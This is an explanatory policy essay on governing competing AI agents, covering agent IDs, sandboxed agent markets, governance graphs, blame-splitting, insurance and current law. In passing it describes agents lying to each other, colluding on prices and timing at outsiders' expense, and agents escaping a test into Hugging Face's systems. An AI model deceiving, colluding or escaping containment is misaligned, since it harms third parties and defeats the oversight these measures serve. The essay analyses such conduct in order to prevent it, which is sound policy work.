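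Competing agents, unlike aircraft, may have a reason to lie to each other. The supplier's agent could falsely claim that its installation was an urgent security fix. Agents can also use a channel to make deals at other people's expense, as the price-fixing agents in the previous section did. On the clinic's server, they might agree to do all their work at nine in the morning, which could suit both firms but be the worst time for patients.

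Such deals would be harder to make if agents could fill in only a few fixed fields and the clinic could read their messages. They would still be possible, since some agents matched prices just by watching a public list.

### Agent IDs and registries

A bystander can't settle a conflict between AI agents without knowing whom to call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents to shape how they deal with one another. One is an agent ID, a record attached to a particular agent that can include what system it runs on, what certificates it holds and who is responsible for it.

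In one possible ID system, the supplier proves its identity to an issuer, which gives the agent a digital credential. The agent signs each request with the credential, and the server checks the signature and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. The server then logs the ID with the change. The server does not need the owner's name, because the issuer can keep it and release it after a complaint or a court order.

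OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites, so that a site can tell them from an impostor's. EU financial market rules require trade reports to identify the algorithm that made the decision. But a bank needs more than a signature because, as Business Quarter explains, it has to know which system started a transaction, whom that system represented and what authority it had.

Bank Underground goes further and suggests mandatory registration. This could make agents traceable to their owners, as number plates do for cars, but thieves can steal credentials, and a single owner can register a thousand agents unless the issuer checks for it. Honest owners who lack the right documents may be unable to register. Issuers would also hold a record of what people's agents do, and could shut someone out by withdrawing a credential.

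Unregistered agents could also pose as people. If websites respond by asking everyone without an agent ID to prove that they are human, the burden falls on people who have never used an agent. IDs also do not stop the conflict between the clinic's two agents, since both might have valid IDs throughout.

### Separate markets for agents

Another way to protect outsiders is to have agents compete in a market separated from the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe agent markets as sandbox economies and consider how permeable each one is, meaning how easily money and trouble can pass between it and the human economy. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge unless people design something different.

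A designed market might give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold credits worth $50 million and can exchange at most $1 million worth a day. If the credits crash, panic selling can reach the outside economy only at that rate, so people have time to respond. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving each person's agent the same starting budget to bid with, so that rich owners can't outbid everyone else.

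Bank Underground similarly proposes a two-tier financial system, in which one tier leaves people's control of their own money unchanged and the other ringfences agents' finances.

The gate is the weak point because agents that expect it to close have a reason to get their money out first, as Chinese investors may have done before the trading halts of 2016. A tighter gate also makes the market less useful, because people want agents to buy real things.

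The clinic's equivalent is a copy of the server with invented patients. The agents can fight there indefinitely, and the clinic moves a version to the real server only after testing it. This would prevent nearly all the damage, except from faults that appear only with real patients. The agents must also be unable to get out of the copy, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's systems.

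### Public rules with automatic penalties

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, who also ran the electricity experiment described earlier, tested a "governance graph" for enforcing rules among agents. This public document lists the states an agent can be in, what moves it between them, the penalty for each breach and how the agent can return to good standing. A program looks for evidence of breaches and applies the listed penalties, and a log that nobody can edit without being detected records each step.

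The agents ran firms in a simulated market and chose how much to produce. They could raise prices by jointly limiting output. The researchers compared a market with no rules, one where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and one with a governance graph. They ran each version 90 times across six combinations of models.

| Version | Severe collusion | Average severity score |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% of runs | 3.1 |
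| Governance graph | 5.6% of runs | 1.8 |

The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement, but adding penalties made a large difference across models from different companies. However, a simulation gives the enforcer an unusually good view of every firm and keeps penalised firms from returning under new names. Real enforcement would need IDs to prevent such returns. Publishing the rules helps honest agents comply, but it also shows dishonest ones which signs of collusion to avoid.

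Under the graph, an agent on the clinic's server might get a warning for its first undeclared change and lose access for a day after its second. Nobody would need to work out what either agent intended. An agent that harmed patients in a way the document didn't list would face no penalty.

### Tracing and dividing the blame

No court, insurer or tax office can make an agent's owner pay without first identifying the owner. The clinic would have to trace the server's log to a credential, the credential to an account and the account to a firm, then show what the firm had authorised the agent to do. If one of these records is missing, the clinic bears the loss.

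Dividing the blame is harder still. Suppose the fight costs the clinic $3,000. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. The fight would not have happened without the supplier's agent, or without the contractor's. By this test, each caused the whole $3,000, so the two shares add up to twice the loss.

When many agents together cause a failure, asking whether it would have happened without a particular agent can leave nobody to pay for the damage. For example, if a service can handle 300 agents and 400 overload it, removing any one of them would not prevent the failure, so no single agent counts as its cause.

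The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the loss. It charges each agent for the average harm that agent adds across all possible orders of arrival. The 301st arrival causes the overload, and each agent has a 1 in 400 chance of being in that position, so each owes 1/400 of the loss. By the same method, the clinic's two firms owe $1,500 each.

Splitting the loss between the firms can weaken their reason to take care, even though it looks fair. Suppose either firm could have prevented the fight by spending $2,000 on a shared calendar of changes. That is less than the $3,000 loss but more than either firm's share, so neither buys it. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar problem in teams in 1982. One solution is to charge each firm the full $3,000, give the clinic the $3,000 it lost and put the other $3,000 in a public fund. Paying the clinic all $6,000 would let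 it profit from its own outages.

Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect full damages from either firm, and the two firms then settle their shares. This protects the clinic if one firm is bankrupt or untraceable, but a careful firm may end up paying for a careless one. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let victims of the drug DES recover damages from its makers in proportion to their sales, because the victims could not tell whose pills had harmed them. A court could similarly divide liability for an overload by each owner's share of the traffic.

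Legislators have settled only some questions of liability for AI agents. Since January 2026, companies sued in California have not been able to defend themselves by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes companies jointly liable when more than one is responsible. It covers injuries and damaged property but not a clinic's lost income, and the victim still has to show a defect, which is difficult when both agents worked as designed. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Breeden lists disputes and liability among the unresolved issues with payments by agents.

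### Insurance and taxes

Insurance can pay victims sooner than a lawsuit would. If the clinic required both firms to insure their agents, it could file a claim without first proving that either firm had the money. Insurers could also charge less for agents that use locks and declare their plans.

Agents that share a model are difficult to insure because they can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss. It expects to pay $1 million a year, and if the losses are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than $2 million. If the agents always fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $100 million in about one year in a hundred. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI.

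No insurance policy covers an agent that nobody can trace. Britain's motor insurers solved a similar problem with a shared fund, paid for through drivers' premiums, that compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A fund for agents would compensate patients even when tracing fails, but careful owners would pay for harm caused by other owners' agents.

A tax or fee needs less proof because it applies to each action, whether or not harm follows. If a minute offline costs the clinic $50, it could charge $100 for every change. The firms would then have a reason to stop after a few rounds and talk. Base's minimum fee similarly discouraged spam from trading bots. But a fee won't always end a fight, since the bots on Ethereum kept bidding after the prize was no longer worth winning.

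### Law, tests and proposals

Only a few of these measures bind anyone today, and most of the laws were written for trading algorithms.

| Measure | Law | In use or under test | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Price limits in share markets, which also cover AI agents' trades | Reversal limits for Wikipedia's editors | Market-wide stops aimed at faulty AI |
| Kill switches | Order cancellation for trading firms in the EU | Shutdown tests on models | Cutting agents off from payments |
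| IDs | Algorithm labels on EU trade reports | Signed requests to websites | Registration of all agents |
| Separate markets | None | Simulated markets for research | Agent currencies with controlled gates |
| Automatic penalties | None | Governance graphs in simulation | Use in real markets |
| Liability | California's ban on the autonomy defence; EU product rules | None | Formulas for dividing blame among many agents |

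The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, requires high-risk AI systems to let a person interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. This requirement is law but does not apply yet.

The Bank of England's own proposals are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called "Principals and Agents". Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, make price swings worse and threaten liquidity. Hall had already explored two ways that AI models might endanger financial stability in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*

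The Bank has joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a project to test such fears by putting language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed the work as ongoing in June. The researchers plan to compare the models with traders that follow fixed rules, and to study what makes the models act alike and how they amplify shocks. They also want to try interventions that change the models' behaviour. Breeden suggested that this work could examine market-wide stops and whether agents' goals could include public aims such as stability.

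According to Business Quarter, the committee believes firms have so far made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. It wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The UK Treasury also plans to consult on how payment rules should change for agents.
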